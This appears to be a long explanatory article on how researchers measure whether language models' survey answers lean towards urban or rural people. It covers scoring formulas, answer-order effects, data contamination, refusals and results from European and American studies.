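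Even a clear difference between rural and urban raters might not affect the finished model. Raters follow written instructions, and if those tell them to prefer neutral answers on abortion, a rural rater and an urban one may pick the same answer even though they disagree on the issue. A rater's background can matter more when the instructions leave more to taste. On contested subjects, the people who write the instructions could therefore have more influence than the raters, wherever either group lives.

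### From writers to values

Suppose that rural people really do write less than their share of the training text. How far would that move a model's values?

A simple calculation shows roughly how much a shortage of rural writers could shift the views in a text. Suppose a fifth of a country's people are rural and the rest are urban, and that 64% of urban people and 40% of rural people think newcomers strengthen society, as in Pew's 2018 survey. Overall, 59% agree. If rural people write only a tenth of the text, and the text reflects its writers' views exactly, agreement in the text rises to 62%. If they write none of it, agreement rises to 64%. In general, the shift equals the shortfall in the rural share multiplied by the gap between the two groups, which in the first case is 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 percentage points.

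A shift that small usually wouldn't change which answer is the most common, so a model that always gave the most common answer would agree with the statement in all three cases. A model that matched the national figure of 59% would still be 5 points from urban people and 19 from rural people, because most people are urban. So a positive value skew isn't evidence that rural people are missing from the training text.

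The calculation assumes that a model averages its writers' opinions, which isn't how pretraining works. A model can learn to continue a parish newsletter in one way and a student magazine in another. Post-training then favours some of these ways of writing in the assistant's default answers, which could make the final skew much larger than the imbalance in the text, or reverse it.

Where a writer lives also doesn't reliably indicate the values in the writing. A rural student's report on a basketball game contains no opinion on immigration, and a London newspaper may quote a farmer at length. Rural people who write online may also differ from their neighbours. Someone who blogs about novels from a farmhouse may have more in common with a city graduate than with the family next door. If rural bloggers are unusual in this way, adding more of their blogs to the training text would do little to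 make it represent rural opinion.

In Europe, Wightman and colleagues found a clear lean towards educated people but none towards cities, which matches the more robust half of the school newspaper results. But this match doesn't show that filters caused the lean, since raters or their instructions could produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with different shares of rural and less educated writers, put them through the same post-training, and give them the same survey.

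## How is a value skew calculated from survey answers?

To calculate a value skew, researchers ask a model and people the same survey questions, measure how far the model's answers are from those of urban respondents and from those of rural respondents, and subtract one distance from the other. Choices at every step can change the size of the skew, and some can change its sign.

### Choosing the questions and asking them

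The choice of questions limits which disagreements can affect the skew. Wightman and colleagues used every question on values and opinions in the eleventh European Social Survey that wasn't specific to one country. Of these 47 questions, 21 come from a short form of the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard test of personal values. Each describes an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person. The other 26 cover trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and a few political subjects. None of the 47 is about immigration, the subject on which Maxwell found a gap between Europe's big cities and its countryside. A model's answers on immigration could therefore match those of city people without affecting its score.

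Wightman and colleagues told the model what the two ends of the scale meant and asked for a whole number. They kept only the most frequent of 20 answers to each question. This left out little of the variation in Claude Opus 4.6's answers, since it gave the same answer every time on 77% of questions. It left out a lot for DeepSeek V4, which gave the same answer every time on only 15%.

The way a program draws answers from a model can matter even more. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models. Some prompts asked only for a number, and others asked for a justification first. The program either always took the most probable next word or sampled among the probable ones. When Mistral's model wrote justifications, its mean squared difference from American averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was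 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 without. By the same measure, the American and British populations differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian populations by 0.069. So with sampling, the model looked about as close to Americans as another Western country is, but without sampling it looked further from them than any of the populations compared were from each other. Libovický recommends asking for reasoning first and drawing dozens of samples.

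Some studies estimate a model's distribution of answers without repeated sampling. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) treated the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as its distribution of opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) asked models to write out a percentage for each option, because letter probabilities can be badly calibrated and aren't available for some models. But the written percentages may reflect what a model has learned about public opinion rather than how it would answer by default.

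### From replies to numbers

A model often replies with a sentence or a paragraph, and a program has to find the answer in it. Wightman and colleagues used fixed rules, which were right for 97.6% of the 127 longer replies they checked by hand. Reading only the first word is riskier. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier research in which the most probable first token (a word or part of one) often didn't match the answer the model went on to write.

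Some replies contain no usable answer. In the European study, these made up 21% of replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% from GPT-5.5. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues dropped any question that at least one model never answered. Most of the dropped questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions. One was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

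Dropping questions that a model refuses to answer can shrink a skew, because people tend to be more divided on controversial subjects. The eight questions in Pew's 2018 table have an average urban-rural gap of 13.5 percentage points. Without the questions on immigration, same-sex marriage and abortion, which a cautious model might refuse to answer, the average gap falls to 10.4 points. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the main score but separately compared models' refusal rates with people's, which at least shows how much the score leaves out.

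Researchers combine people's answers within each group using survey weights. Wightman and colleagues used weights that correct each country's sample but not weights that scale countries to their populations, to keep large countries from driving the results. Each country's share of a rural group pooled this way may therefore differ from its share of Europe's rural population.

### Scoring one person at a time

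Wightman and colleagues gave each person a score for each question:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / *R*

Here *R* is the number of options. If a person answers 4 on a 5-point question and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The two answers can't be more than four points apart, so the score can't fall below 0.2. On a question that runs from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, the minimum is about 0.09. Complete disagreement therefore lowers the score slightly more on longer scales.

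Each person's alignment score is an average over the questions, and each group's score is the average over its members. Higher scores mean closer answers. The value skew is the urban score minus the rural score, so a positive skew means the model's answers are closer, on average, to those of urban people.

In an example 4-point question, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of urban people choose options 1 to 4, compared with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of rural people. The table shows the average scores for each answer the model could give.

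| Model's answer | Urban score | Rural score | Value skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.775 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

Option 1 is the most common answer among urban people, but a model that chooses option 2 gets a higher alignment score with them, because fewer of them gave answers far from 2. Its skew is also much smaller. A high alignment score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares a group's most common view.

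The score also depends on how much people within a group disagree, so a model can score differently with two groups that have the same average answer. If everyone in one group answers 3 on a 5-point question and another group splits evenly between 2 and 4, a model that answers 3 scores 1.0 with the first group and 0.8 with the second.

### Comparing whole distributions

The Wasserstein-1 distance compares all of a model's answers with all of a group's. It measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Zhao and colleagues rescale the options to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the distance from cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers at or below each point on the scale:

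*W* = ∫ |*U* − *V*|

*U* and *V* are the two cumulative distributions, and the integral adds up the gap between them along the scale. Suppose that a model answers the 4-point question many times and chooses options 1 to 4 in 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of cases. The cumulative shares are:

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | All options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban people | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
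| Rural people | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The gaps between the model and urban people are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Neighbouring options are a third of the scale apart, so the distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.067. For rural people, it is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.233. The value skew is the difference between the two unrounded distances, which is 0.167 to three decimal places.

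Santurkar and colleagues turned this distance into an alignment score. They numbered the options from 1 to *N*, left out refusals, and averaged over the questions:

alignment = average of (1 − *W* / (*N* − 1))

Dividing by *N* − 1 has the same effect as rescaling the options to run from 0 to 1. A model's representativeness for a group is the alignment between its default answers and the group's answers. In the example, representativeness is 0.933 for urban people and 0.767 for rural people. Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset from 1,498 Pew questions and 60 American demographic groups. When the last option was a hedge, such as "about the same", they placed it at the average position of the other options instead of at the end of the scale.

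Another common measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, ignores the order of the options. If *p* is the share of people who choose an option and *q* is the model's share,

divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

The formula compares the two shares for each option and adds up the results. It doesn't account for the order of the options, so rearranging them leaves the total unchanged. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with 1. A model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 get the same divergence, even though the first is much closer to people's views.

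The choice of measure can affect which setups appear closest to human answers. In Libovický's experiments, scores from Kullback-Leibler divergence and mean squared difference correlated strongly across setups for Mistral's model (0.83) but only weakly for Llama 3 (0.28).

The person-by-person score is closely related to the Wasserstein distance. A group's average distance from a single model answer equals the Wasserstein distance between the group's answers and those of a model that always gives that answer. But the two approaches produce very different numbers. Liu and colleagues, who compare distributions using Santurkar and colleagues' formula, report an average alignment of 0.86 between GPT-5 and 66 countries and regions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 in the European study, which compares individuals with a single model answer. The surveys and models also differ, but much of the gap probably comes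 from the difference in method, so scores from the two approaches shouldn't be ranked together.

Agreement with individual respondents and agreement with the overall distribution of answers can move in opposite directions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) used persona prompting to predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. Writing the prompt like a formal survey record improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals about federal oversight of vaccine safety, scored with partial credit for near misses, but moved the model's overall distribution of answers further from the real one.

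### Why the skew can't exceed the human gap

Distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from the model to rural people by way of urban people gives

distance(model, rural) ≤ distance(model, urban) + distance(urban, rural)

This holds for the Wasserstein distance because it holds for the cumulative shares at every point on the scale, and the distance just adds up those gaps. Subtracting distance(model, urban) from both sides leaves the value skew on the left:

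value skew ≤ distance(urban, rural)

Swapping urban and rural gives the same limit in the other direction. In the example, the urban-rural distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.167, so the model has the largest possible skew.

On a yes-or-no question, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in percentages. By Pew's figures, the skew therefore can't exceed 0.24 on whether newcomers strengthen American society or 0.02 on being very satisfied with one's social life. A skew of 0.02 would be trivial on the first question but the largest possible on the second. Small skews are expected wherever urban and rural people barely differ, so researchers should report the human gap next to the skew.

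Researchers should report both distances as well as the skew. In the example, the model chooses option 1 more often than urban people do, but a model that matched them exactly would also have a skew of 0.167. In an average over many questions, a lean towards rural people on religion could also cancel out a lean towards urban people on immigration.

### Separating place from education, income and country

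Demographic differences between urban and rural populations can by themselves produce a raw (unadjusted) skew. Suppose a model's alignment score is 0.70 with graduates and 0.66 with everyone else, wherever they live. If 35% of urban adults and 19% of rural adults are graduates, as in Pew's county figures, the model's average score is 0.674 with urban adults and 0.668 with rural adults. The model has a small urban skew even though place has no effect on the scores.

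Differences between countries can also produce a skew in a pooled European sample. Suppose everyone in one country scores 0.70 and everyone in another scores 0.60. If 80% of the farm residents but only 40% of the big-city residents come from the first country, the averages are 0.68 for farms and 0.64 for cities. This gives a rural skew of 0.04, although farm and city people score the same within each country.

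Regression handles several such differences at once:

score = *a* + *b* × rural + *c* × graduate + *d* × income + country effect + error

"Rural" and "graduate" are 1 for people with that trait and 0 for everyone else, and the country effect lets each country have its own average. The coefficient *b* estimates how much a rural person's score differs from that of an urban person with the same education and income in the same country. The adjusted value skew is −*b*. Scoring people one at a time makes this adjustment possible, because a Wasserstein distance describes a whole group and can't go into a regression of individuals.

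Huang and Lee show why the traits need to be in the same regression. Republicans, older people and less educated people all had larger prediction errors on some questions, but these groups overlap. In a regression with six traits, party was the only trait associated with larger errors on vaccine safety in all three models. Education still mattered in two of them, while income and religion had no distinguishable effect in any. Huang and Lee didn't include settlement type, so their regression can't show whether rural people would still have had larger errors after accounting for the other traits.

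Reweighting works for both kinds of score. To give the rural group the same share of graduates as the urban group, researchers would count each rural graduate 35/19 = 1.84 times and each rural non-graduate 65/81 = 0.80 times. To adjust for many traits at once, researchers use inverse propensity weighting. They divide each person's survey weight by the estimated probability that someone with the same traits belongs to that person's group. A rural person whose traits are more typical of city people therefore counts for more.

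Wightman and colleagues used this method to compare countries, not settlement types. The method becomes fragile when some people are very unusual for their group, because they get enormous weights. To limit those weights, they raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, which affected 4.6% of respondents. Israel's score, about 0.02 below the average before reweighting, then rose to roughly the average. When they dropped the unusual respondents instead, the score stayed near its original value. A comparison of cities and farms could have the same problem if, for example, hardly any farm residents in the sample work in finance.

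Adjustment can also remove too much, because controlling for education hides any effect that place has on who gets a degree. A study therefore needs both the raw skew, which shows whether rural people get answers further from their own views, whatever the reason, and the adjusted skew, which shows whether living in the countryside makes a difference among otherwise similar people.

### How certain is the result?

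Wightman and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for a score. They drew a new sample of respondents from the original one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the score. They did this 5,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

With 50,116 respondents, that range is tiny. DeepSeek V4's overall score had an interval of 0.608 to 0.609, but this treats the model's answers as fixed. When Wightman and colleagues also resampled the model's 20 replies to each question, the interval widened to between 0.594 and 0.650. The differences between groups were much more stable, because a change in the model's answer tends to move every group's score similarly. Comparisons between two groups are therefore more trustworthy than the alignment scores themselves.

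Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions and prompt. Researchers could resample the questions in the same way to see whether a skew depends on only a few of them. Small groups need extra care because chance makes their answers look further from a model's than they are. This problem is worst for regions.

### Does the order of the options decide the answer?

A model can have a large value skew even if its answers don't depend on the question. If a model chose at random among the four options in the example, its distance would be 0.167 from urban people and 0.033 from rural people. It would have a rural skew of 0.133 only because rural people's answers are more evenly spread.

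*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports a similar result for 43 models that were given American census questions. The models favoured options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers corrected for this by randomising the order of the options, the models' answers were close to random. The models therefore seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

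Newer models are less sensitive to the order of answer options, but the order still affects their answers. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran 167,400 interviews with nine models on 62 World Values Survey questions. All nine chose an option more often when it came last. After the researchers reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of questions, while the smallest Llama model never did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used persona prompts with two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Reversing the options changed about 10% of the answers to General Social Survey questions and 14% to 23% of those to World Values Survey questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that successive generations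 of GPT models have become more stable under reordering, though it tested choices between gambles instead of values.

Rewording a question seems to affect a model's answers less than reordering the options. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often four families of models gave their most common answer across different versions of a question. On opinion questions, the figure was 93% when the researchers swapped in synonyms, 89% when they rephrased the instruction and 33% when they changed the order of the options. The 33% may exaggerate the effect of order, because it's unclear whether choosing the same option in a new position counted as the same answer. The study describes tracking the correct answer through each shuffle, but opinion questions don't have one.

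These effects are large compared with the differences between groups of people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed scales and varied whether models answered in numbers or words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20. In the 4-point example, the average answers are 0.27 for the model, 0.33 for urban people and 0.50 for rural people. Moving the model's average by 0.20 towards the rural end would bring it to 0.47, turning the urban skew into a rural one.

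Williams and colleagues dealt with this by reversing the scale in half of their samples and converting the answers back. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can automatically reverse or shuffle options and paraphrase questions. Averaging over both orders cancels a consistent preference for one position, but it can also hide the fact that a model's answers don't depend on the question. A model that always picked the last option would have half its converted answers at each end of the scale, as a sharply divided population would. Researchers should therefore report the skew for each version as well as the average.

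Wording can also matter if a model tends to agree with the statements it is given. Questionnaires often include negated statements, so that somebody with consistent views has to agree with some and disagree with others. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), one model answered most negated statements as if they were positive. If such a model agreed both that children should learn obedience and that they shouldn't, its apparent values would depend on which statement the survey used.

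### Models that stay near the middle

Mid-scale answers are never very far from anyone's, but they are closer to those of groups whose members avoid the ends of the scale. If rural people were more likely than urban people to choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", a model that always answered in the middle would appear closer to urban people, even though it never agreed or disagreed with anything.

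Wightman and colleagues checked for this by scoring an imaginary model that always chose the exact midpoint. Any difference between groups in its scores must come from how strongly people answer. Mistral Large and at least one of the Claude models tended towards the middle, which could partly explain some groups' results, but the midpoint model didn't reproduce the overall pattern. Researchers can do the same check for a value skew by calculating the midpoint model's skew and comparing it with the real model's.

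A model can avoid the ends of a scale without choosing the neutral option. In *Probable but Not Valid*, 27% of people's answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with 2.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Yet when Huang and Lee asked the same model to predict answers about vaccine safety, it never chose "neither agree nor disagree", which 26% of respondents had picked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for 5% of respondents. A midpoint model therefore only roughly approximates a cautious one, and a study should also show how often the real model used each option.

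### Has the model seen the survey before?

As Wightman and colleagues warned, models may already have been trained on the surveys that researchers use to test them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, including the 40-question version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire. They hid the most informative word in each question, and the models filled it in correctly 39% of the time on average, while GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. GPT-5 could also apply the scoring rules well enough to produce almost any profile on request. When told which score to aim for on an item, it missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would have missed by about 2.

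A model that recognises a survey question about obedience may give the answer it associates with a well-adjusted person, which makes the test a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere. That alone wouldn't pull it towards urban or rural people, but having memorised published results could. These are usually national averages, so in a mostly urban country a model that repeated them would be closer to city people. Huang and Lee asked their models to recall the published answer distributions for their questions, and the models answered that they couldn't. This is weak evidence that the published results had no effect, because a model may be unable to recite a figure that still influences its answers.

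Using newer data helps, which is partly why Chen and colleagues limited their General Social Survey data to 2016–2024. But it doesn't remove the problem, and neither does switching to the European Social Survey, which has asked some of the same questions since 2002. A cleaner test would ask new questions of both people and a model whose training ended before the survey.

### From multiple choice to ordinary conversation

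A model could choose the progressive option on a questionnaire about obedience and then give quite traditional advice about a teenager who won't come home on time, or the reverse. People ask chatbots for advice like this, but hardly anyone asks them to rate obedience from 1 to 5.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several recent studies and reports that the values models state often don't match the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 situations, each with four possible actions that reflect different values. People and models both chose actions and filled in the Portrait Value Questionnaire, so researchers can compare their stated values with their choices. Choosing actions is closer to real use than filling in a questionnaire, though it is still multiple choice.

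Answers to different questions are also related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers correlated across people and across repeated runs of a model. The setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' had a pattern of correlations that differed from theirs by 1.62, while the patterns of any two countries differed by only 0.64 to 0.95. So a model can match urban people on every individual question and still combine the answers in a way that few urban people would.

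Survey-based skews can still be informative despite these results. If a skew keeps its sign when researchers reverse the options, reword the questions and let the model explain its answers, it is at least a stable feature of how the model answers surveys. To find out whether it carries over to conversation, researchers would need to write up everyday dilemmas, ask urban and rural people which advice they would want, and compare their choices with the model's advice. Dilemmas collected from Reddit may leave out some that are common in the countryside, such as which child should take over the farm, because urban Americans are more likely than rural ones to use the site.

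## Are unprompted models closer to urban or to rural people?

In the largest European comparison, models' default answers don't lean consistently towards those of city residents. Of the five settlement types, their answers are closest to those of people on farms or in the countryside, though this may have more to do with which countries those people live in. The same models' answers clearly lean towards those of people with more education and money. In the United States, the best-known study found that some models' answers lean towards those of educated people, but it didn't compare urban and rural respondents.

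### The first American comparison

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with respondents to 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. They grouped the respondents by 12 traits, including education, income, religion, party and census region, but not by whether they lived in urban or rural areas, even though one of the surveys, from 2018, was about urban, suburban and rural communities.

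The table shows alignment scores for two of the OpenAI models: davinci, which was only pretrained, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Northeast | 0.788 | 0.704 |
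| Midwest | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| South | 0.794 | 0.695 |
| West | 0.790 | 0.703 |

Davinci was closer to people who hadn't finished high school than to postgraduates, by 0.026. Text-davinci-001 was about equally close to both groups. Text-davinci-002 was closer to postgraduates by 0.016, and text-davinci-003 by 0.032.

The regional order also flipped, with davinci matching the South best of the four regions and text-davinci-003 matching it worst. But text-davinci-003 was only 0.009 closer to the Northeast than to the South, less than a third of its education gap. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the regional gap shrank to 0.007 and the education gap grew to 0.039.

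Training on human feedback doesn't always shift a model from the views of less educated people to those of graduates. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's later models match resemble the raters described in an OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. But AI21's feedback-trained model still matched the least educated group best (0.812, against 0.789 for postgraduates).

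The scores of the pretrained models are also hard to interpret. Ada, by far the smallest of these models, had the highest score with nearly every group. This is more likely because it spread its probability across the options, which brings a model close to any group whose own answers are spread out, than because it understood Americans better than models hundreds of times its size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem with census questions. Spread-out probabilities can't explain text-davinci-003's scores, because that model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option.

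Party affiliation gives a rough idea of how large an American urban skew might have been. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 with Democrats and 0.679 with Republicans. If the Democratic share were 25 percentage points higher in cities than in the countryside, and the Republican share 25 points lower, party alone would produce an urban skew of about 0.01 (0.25 × 0.039). This is a guess about one old model, and the skew would probably vary by topic, since the model was closest to conservatives on religion.

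### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

Wightman and colleagues included settlement type among the 15 social and demographic traits in their comparison of ten commercial models with European respondents.

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare groups despite these differences, Wightman and colleagues subtracted each model's overall score from its score with each group, then averaged these deviations across the ten models. A positive deviation means the models match a group better than they match respondents in general.

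How well the models matched people showed no obvious pattern from the most urban settlements to the most rural. The models matched people in the suburbs better than people in big cities, and they matched people on farms or in the countryside best, with a deviation of +0.0145. If the models' values came from cities, they should have matched big-city residents best and farm residents worst.

Since the average deviation across all respondents is zero, everyone outside the farm and countryside group must average slightly below zero. The value skew between that group and everyone else is therefore about −0.015, a slight rural lean. This doesn't necessarily apply to rural people as a whole, because people in country villages are a separate group. More than half of respondents in Switzerland put themselves in the village group in 2016.

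The results for education and money were much more regular. People with more education had higher scores, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. Scores were also higher for people with higher incomes, people who found it easier to live on their income, and people whose families had fewer financial difficulties during their childhood. White-collar workers scored higher than manual workers, and unemployed people tended to score low.

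### How big are these differences?

A deviation of 0.0145 is hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts each difference into the number of questions on which one group is one option closer to the models than the other. On a question with five options, moving one option closer to the model raises a person's score by 0.2. About 40 questions counted towards the European results, so one such move raises the average by 0.005. The conversion is approximate because some questions had six or eleven options.

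| Comparison | Difference in score | Questions on which one group is one option closer |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 18 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 10 |
| People who find it easiest and hardest to live on their household income | 0.0385 | 8 |
| Farm or countryside residents and all respondents | 0.0145 | 3 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 2 |

The country row compares the best-matched country, Sweden, with the worst-matched, Bulgaria, and the religion row compares the denominations at opposite ends, Protestants and Muslims. The farm and countryside row compares one group with the average, so it understates the spread between settlement types. If big-city residents were 0.01 below average, for example, the gap between them and farm residents would be 0.0245, still smaller than the gap for household income.

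### Which countries do the farm residents live in?

The European settlement figures pool all 30 countries, which could explain the result for farms. The models match Scandinavian and central European countries best, and some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. If people on farms or in the countryside come disproportionately from well-matched countries, their average score will be high even if the models don't match them better than city people in any country.

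Suppose a fifth of all respondents live in countries that score 0.04 above average and the rest in countries that score 0.01 below it. If half of the countryside residents came from the well-matched countries, their deviation would be +0.015 (0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.01), almost exactly the observed figure.

There are reasons to suspect something like this. In the Nordic countries, many rural people live in scattered houses and would presumably choose "farm or home in the countryside" on the survey's card. Rural Bulgarians more often live in villages and would choose "country village". The number of people interviewed in each country also matters, because Wightman and colleagues didn't weight countries by population. The survey had 1,609 respondents in Montenegro and only 1,230 in Sweden.

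This is a hypothesis, and the study's country analysis doesn't test it. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries a similar social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. So settlement type and the other traits don't explain why Sweden scores higher than Bulgaria. To test whether countries explain why farms score higher than cities, researchers would have to give every settlement type the same mix of countries.

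The study reports no such adjusted estimate for settlement type. A heat map in its appendix makes the right comparison, showing how far each group is from its own country's average, but it doesn't combine the countries into a single figure. Wightman and colleagues have published their code, and the survey data are also public, so other researchers could run a regression with country effects. The adjustment might remove the rural lean or even reveal an urban one. If city people scored 0.01 higher than farm people within every country, farm people could still score higher in the pooled results if the two groups were spread differently enough across countries.

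### Does the education gradient have the same problem?

Some of the gap between religious denominations is probably a gap between countries, since Sweden has more Protestants than Bulgaria, which is mostly Orthodox. The same is probably true of the gap between people who feel differently about their household income, since more people struggle to get by in poorer countries.

The results by income decile are more reliable. The European Social Survey sorts households into tenths of their own country's income distribution, so the top decile contains rich Bulgarians as well as rich Swedes. Wealthy countries therefore can't dominate the top decile, and the gradient has to come mostly from differences within countries.

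The evidence on education is less direct. Wightman and colleagues predicted individual respondents' scores from their country, from the 15 traits, and from both together. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model. Country and traits together explained 28% to 43%, substantially more than either alone. Some of the traits must therefore matter within countries. Education is likely one of them, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of income or occupation.

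Country also matters most when researchers describe a respondent to the model. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the same survey round and found that adding a country's name to a short description improved predictions of national averages far more than adding further personal details did.

### Who else lives in cities and suburbs?

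If European farm residents are less likely than city people to have degrees, as rural Americans are, the education gradient alone would lower their score relative to city people's. Something else must more than offset this, whether their country, another trait or living in the countryside.

Demographic differences could explain the suburbs' lead over big cities. Suburban households are often better off than those in the centre, and the models match better-off people more closely. Big cities also have more residents from ethnic and religious minorities. The deviation was about −0.01 for people who didn't see themselves as part of their country's ethnic majority and −0.035 for Muslims.

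But minorities probably account for only a little of the difference. If Muslims made up 10% of big-city residents and 2% of farm residents, the cities' score would fall by only about 0.003 (0.08 × 0.035) relative to the farms'.

### Do the questions cover what divides city and countryside?

An average over many subjects can hide a skew on the few where urban and rural people disagree. Weckroth and Kemppainen (2023) compared the personal values of urban and rural Europeans using the seventh round of the European Social Survey. The two groups differed most clearly on conservation (tradition, conformity and security) versus openness to change (independence and new experiences).

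About ten of the 21 personal-value questions that Wightman and colleagues used are on these subjects. One asks about following customs and another about looking for adventures. The others cover subjects such as wealth, success and helping people, and the rest of the study's questions are about subjects such as trust and climate change. If the models had an urban skew of 0.04 on the ten relevant questions and none on the other 30, the average skew would be only 0.01.

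The study's questions also left out immigration. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because models refused to answer them, including one that would have been useful here, which asked people to place themselves on a scale from left to right. Respondents often avoided that question too, with 14.9% giving no answer.

Comparing city and farm residents on the personal-value questions alone would focus the comparison on subjects where researchers have found urban-rural differences. It would also reduce the influence of country. Country explained much less of the variation on these questions than on the full set for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, but it remained the most important factor for Claude Opus 4.6.

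### Would a model with no opinions do the same?

The hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint didn't reproduce the main European results, but Wightman and colleagues warn that answering style could still affect the results for some groups. A deviation as small as +0.0145 is especially vulnerable to this effect. If the midpoint model had a deviation of +0.01 for farm residents, most of their advantage could come from how strongly they answer rather than what they think.

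The ten models also provide less evidence than ten independent models would. Two of them are Mistral Medium 3.5 with different amounts of reasoning, so the average counts that model twice. The GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models tend to give similar answers, so they are likely to favour the same groups.

Even so, the group results are similar across models from four companies. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that the groups models favour vary arbitrarily by model and topic. Both findings could be right, because favouritism that changes direction between topics would mostly cancel out over 40 questions, leaving only the leans that many topics share, such as the one towards better-off people.

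Wightman and colleagues used only one English wording for each question, and Libovický showed that the form of a prompt can matter a lot, so the results might differ with other wordings.

### Why education and not place?

People's views may differ more by class than by place, which could explain why models would lean towards graduates but not towards the cities where many graduates live. In Maxwell's data on immigration attitudes in Western Europe, the gap between professionals and manual workers was more than twice the gap between the largest cities and the countryside. A model's answers can lean further towards one group when the two groups' views are further apart.

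Having a degree is also only weakly linked to living in a city. If graduates were as unevenly spread between city and countryside as they are in the United States, a lean of 0.03 towards graduates would give cities an advantage of only about 0.005. Other differences between city and countryside could easily outweigh that.

Rural graduates probably benefit from the models' lean as much as urban ones do. Wightman and colleagues found that a method able to detect the effects of particular combinations of traits predicted scores only slightly better than one that added up the effect of each trait. If the models had matched urban graduates unusually well and rural graduates badly, the more flexible method should have had a clearer advantage. The models' default answers may therefore be closer to the views of a farmer with a doctorate than to those of a cleaner in the capital.

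### Beyond Europe and the United States

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, China and Brazil. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models rated each piece of advice from 1 (putting family or community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with each country's average answer to a related question from the World Values Survey.

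On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than each country's survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than its survey answers.

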